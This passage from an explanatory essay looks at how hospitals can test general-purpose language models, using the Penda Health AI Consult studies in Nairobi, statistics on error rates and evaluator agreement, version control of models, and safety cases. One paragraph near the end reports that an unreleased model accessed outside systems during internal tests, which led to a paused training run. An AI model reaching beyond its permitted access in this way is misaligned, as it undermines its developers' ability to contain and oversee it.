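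The exam questions tested the models, whereas the experiment tested people using them through a chat window. The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and newer models would probably do better when given the scenarios directly, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether users would benefit. The participants were healthy members of the public acting out a scenario, and a trained nurse would know better which symptoms to report.

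### The Nairobi clinics

The best evidence about professionals comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship, see most patients. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added hand-written rules to its record system. Together with other quality work, the rules raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered only some common conditions.

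Penda then built AI Consult, which sends the patient's record to a general-purpose model. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones, or a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge. Clinicians don't have to compose a question, which removes one source of trouble in the British experiment. The model still gets only what they have typed, however.

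Two studies in 2025 compared clinicians who had the second version with colleagues who did not. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the other, a registered randomised trial in which an independent panel judged outcomes.

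| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits, 106 clinicians, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians, 16 clinics |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, and feedback to each clinician on red alerts left unresolved | No added incentives |
| Main measure | Errors that outside physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
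| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |
| Funding | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis | Gates Foundation; OpenAI had no role in the trial but gave Penda computing credits |

### Fewer errors on paper

In the first study, the benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool, AI Consult. During the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda then explained the tool to clinicians, appointed colleagues to coach them, and told each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and treatment errors were 12.7% lower with the tool over the following seven weeks. Engineers had also made the tool faster and refined its instructions during the first month,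 so coaching may not explain the whole improvement. OpenAI counts a capable model as only one of three reasons for the result. The study therefore validated the software together with the way Penda introduced it, and another clinic that bought only the software should not expect the same benefit.

The weakest part of the evidence is the test oracle. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated 5,666 visits. Two of them rated the same visit in about a quarter of cases, and Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa:

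$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

For treatment errors, kappa was 0.22. The physicians found such an error in roughly half of visits, so two of them would agree about 50% of the time by chance. With a kappa of 0.22, they agreed about 61% of the time.

Random disagreement affects both groups of visits alike, so it is more likely to hide a benefit than to create a false one. The difference in note length is more worrying. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote a median of 600 characters per note, compared with 490 for those without it. The physicians saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

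When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the visits instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was larger, at about 20%. They suggest this could be because clinicians who received advice from a language model learned to write notes that such models rate highly. A hospital that tests one language model with another should check a sample of the ratings against its own doctors' judgement.

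Physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the last check of the treatment was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. The colour was therefore informative, but a clinician who took green as clearance would have missed many of the problems that the physicians saw.

Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour is also an unreliable guide to quality here, because those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who were not (12.3%).

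### The randomised trial

The second study measured how often treatment failed, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of the 4,654 others (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit or a harm.

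The raw and adjusted results can show opposite effects because the share of patients seen with the tool varied widely between clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, and at another only 90 of 675 did. In an invented example, the tool lowers the failure rate from 4% to 3% at a clinic with very sick patients, and from 1% to 0.5% at one with healthier patients. If 80% of the tool's patients attend the first clinic and 80% of the others attend the second, the overall failure rate is 2.5% with the tool and 1.6% without it, although the tool helped at both clinics. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

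Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their adjusted estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 32,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, with the same allowance for similarity among patients who see the same clinician. Their results are stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

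It also reports a direct assessment of the advice. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% as unsafe and inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The review did not cover patients for whom the tool should have shown red but didn't.

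Researchers traced no serious harm to the tool among 4,693 patients, but this offers limited reassurance about rare events. By the rule of three (3 divided by the number of patients), the result supports a rate of serious harm below about one in 1,560, provided that the researchers would have recognised every such harm.

The trial validated one product, AI Consult, in routine use. The tool ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1, with a fixed set of written instructions. Agweyu and colleagues tie their results to that version and call the trial a benchmark for its time instead of a lasting estimate of what such tools can do. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so no regulator had set a standard for the tool to meet.

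### What a hospital can still specify

A hospital can write requirements for one use of a general-purpose model, though not for everything the model might do. For that use, the hospital sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions and the patient's data, and ordinary software handles the model's input and output. The table applies this to the invented hospital's proposed tool.

| What the hospital specifies | What someone can check | What stays out of reach |
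|---|---|---|
| Task: recommend "call a doctor" or "continue observations" | The share of deteriorating patients for whom it recommends a call | Performance on any other task |
| Permitted inputs: adults on medical wards, with observations from the last hour | A program blocks every other record | Correct advice for every permitted note |
| Output format: one of the two recommendations, with the readings that support it | A program rejects any other output and compares the readings with the record | Whether those readings really determined the advice |
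| Sources: the hospital's own guideline, included in each prompt | A program confirms that any passage quoted is in the guideline | Whether the advice came from the guideline or from the training text |
| Refusal: no advice when a vital sign is missing | A program enforces this before the model runs | Refusal in dangerous situations that nobody listed |
| Version: a named model release, prompt and temperature | Logs show all three for every recommendation | How the next release will behave |
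| Repeat tests: a stored set of cases, run at every change | Whether the new version stays within the old limits | Failures unlike any of the cases |

The strongest claims in the middle column depend on ordinary programs, which engineers can verify completely. A prompt instruction is weaker because the model may not follow it. Penda put examples in its prompt so that missing vital signs would produce a red alert. Someone has to test how often that works, whereas a few lines of code could check for a missing pulse every time.

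Claims about the quality of the advice remain statistical. To claim a miss rate below 5%, the hospital still needs 59 deteriorating patients without a miss. Writing each patient's note in ten ways produces 590 outputs, but the sample is still 59 patients. The hospital can use the rewritten notes to test separately whether wording alone changes the advice. If it rewrites 300 notes without changing their meaning and the recommendation never changes, it can claim with 95% confidence that rewording of that kind changes fewer than 1% of recommendations.

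Errors by the oracle, here the reviewing doctors, limit such claims. Suppose the hospital wants to show that fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 is unsafe, and has doctors review 3,000. If they wrongly call one safe recommendation in 100 unsafe, even a tool that made no unsafe recommendations would appear to make about 30. If the doctors agree as rarely as the physicians in the Nairobi study did, reviewing more recommendations would not show whether the tool meets the target.

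### When the supplier changes the model

Korom and colleagues describe AI Consult as "model-agnostic" because Penda can replace GPT-4o with another model without rebuilding the tool. After such a change, what Penda learned about when to interrupt a clinician would probably still apply, but the rate of unsafe advice measured with GPT-4o would not. The new model might also rate so many more visits red under the same prompt that clinicians would begin to ignore the alerts.

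Penda's software has a shadow mode, which runs the model and logs its advice without showing it to anyone. The invented hospital could use one to run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 notes. If the versions disagree on 30, doctors need to review only those 30 to learn which does better on this sample. The doctors would not learn how often both versions are wrong, so the hospital still has to repeat its test on deteriorating patients.

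A change of prompt needs the same treatment. Shaw recalls the outage of July 2024, when a faulty configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company first said, in essence, that it had validated its code months earlier and had only released data. A prompt is also a text file, and a manager could edit one sentence without thinking of the result as a new version of a medical tool.

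*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers can update a model without notice, so the owner of a system may be unable to keep using the version it tested. A contract can require notice of updates and a fixed release for a stated period, but not for ever, so the hospital has to budget for testing the replacement or for working without the tool.

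### How much confidence the use requires

Some safety engineers doubt that any of this is enough. Safety engineers traditionally divide a system's requirements into precise requirements for each part, build the parts, and test each part and assembly against the requirements at its level. Shaw cites Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks this process because its results are probabilistic. She agrees that the statistical basis of language models cannot support the firm guarantees that safety engineering needs.

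Yet Shaw would not demand such guarantees everywhere. She wants each project to choose the properties that matter and decide how much confidence each one requires, based on how bad a failure would be and how likely a person is to notice it in time. On this view, an engineer can judge a language model like any other component, and will find it unsuitable for some uses.

Koopman's objection is decisive when the acceptable failure rate is too low to test. Reviewing notes, however many, could not show that a language model will never recommend a drug the patient is allergic to, so a hospital should leave that check to a program that compares the prescription with the allergy list. The objection is much weaker when the acceptable miss rate is 5%, because the evidence for an ordinary deterioration alert is statistical too. But a language model's inputs are harder to sample, and its version is harder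 to keep fixed.

Shaw also warns that people tend to give successful products new tasks, and that the required confidence should rise as they do. A general-purpose model is very easy to use for new tasks. If the hospital gave its nurses a chat window, they could ask about drug doses on the first night, and the tests on deteriorating patients would not cover the answers. A tool that accepts only the patient's record and returns one of two recommendations keeps the use close to what the hospital tested.

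### Safety cases for general-purpose models

As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety case covers deployment in a given context. But a general-purpose model has no single context. The supplier can argue about its general behaviour, but only a hospital using it can describe the ward, the nurses and what happens after a wrong recommendation.

Lee and colleagues explain why older methods of writing safety cases fit these models badly. Engineers normally begin with a specification and known ways for the system to fail, but developers discover much of what a language model can do after training it. There may also be no settled right answer to compare its outputs with. Safety cases then tend to rely on the claim that the new system is no worse than current practice.

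Claiming that a system is "no worse than now" would set a very low bar, because the figures from the first Nairobi study imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for the claims, arguments and evidence in a safety case, linked to live measurements so that the case changes with the system. They illustrate the method with a government tool for evaluating tenders. The example shows how to fill in the templates but does not yet show that they make systems safer.

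In September 2026, OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before training runs for the most advanced models continue. This position concerns training and containment, not fitness for a clinical decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned run and tightened its controls after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests. In a safety case for such a run, the developer would have to argue that it can keep the model contained.

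OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise deals with catastrophic and systemic risks, as defined in US and European laws on the most capable models. A model could meet every such requirement and still recommend routine observations for a patient who is about to collapse. The hospital would have to show for itself that the model is suitable for the ward, using its own patients' notes and the version of the model its nurses will use.
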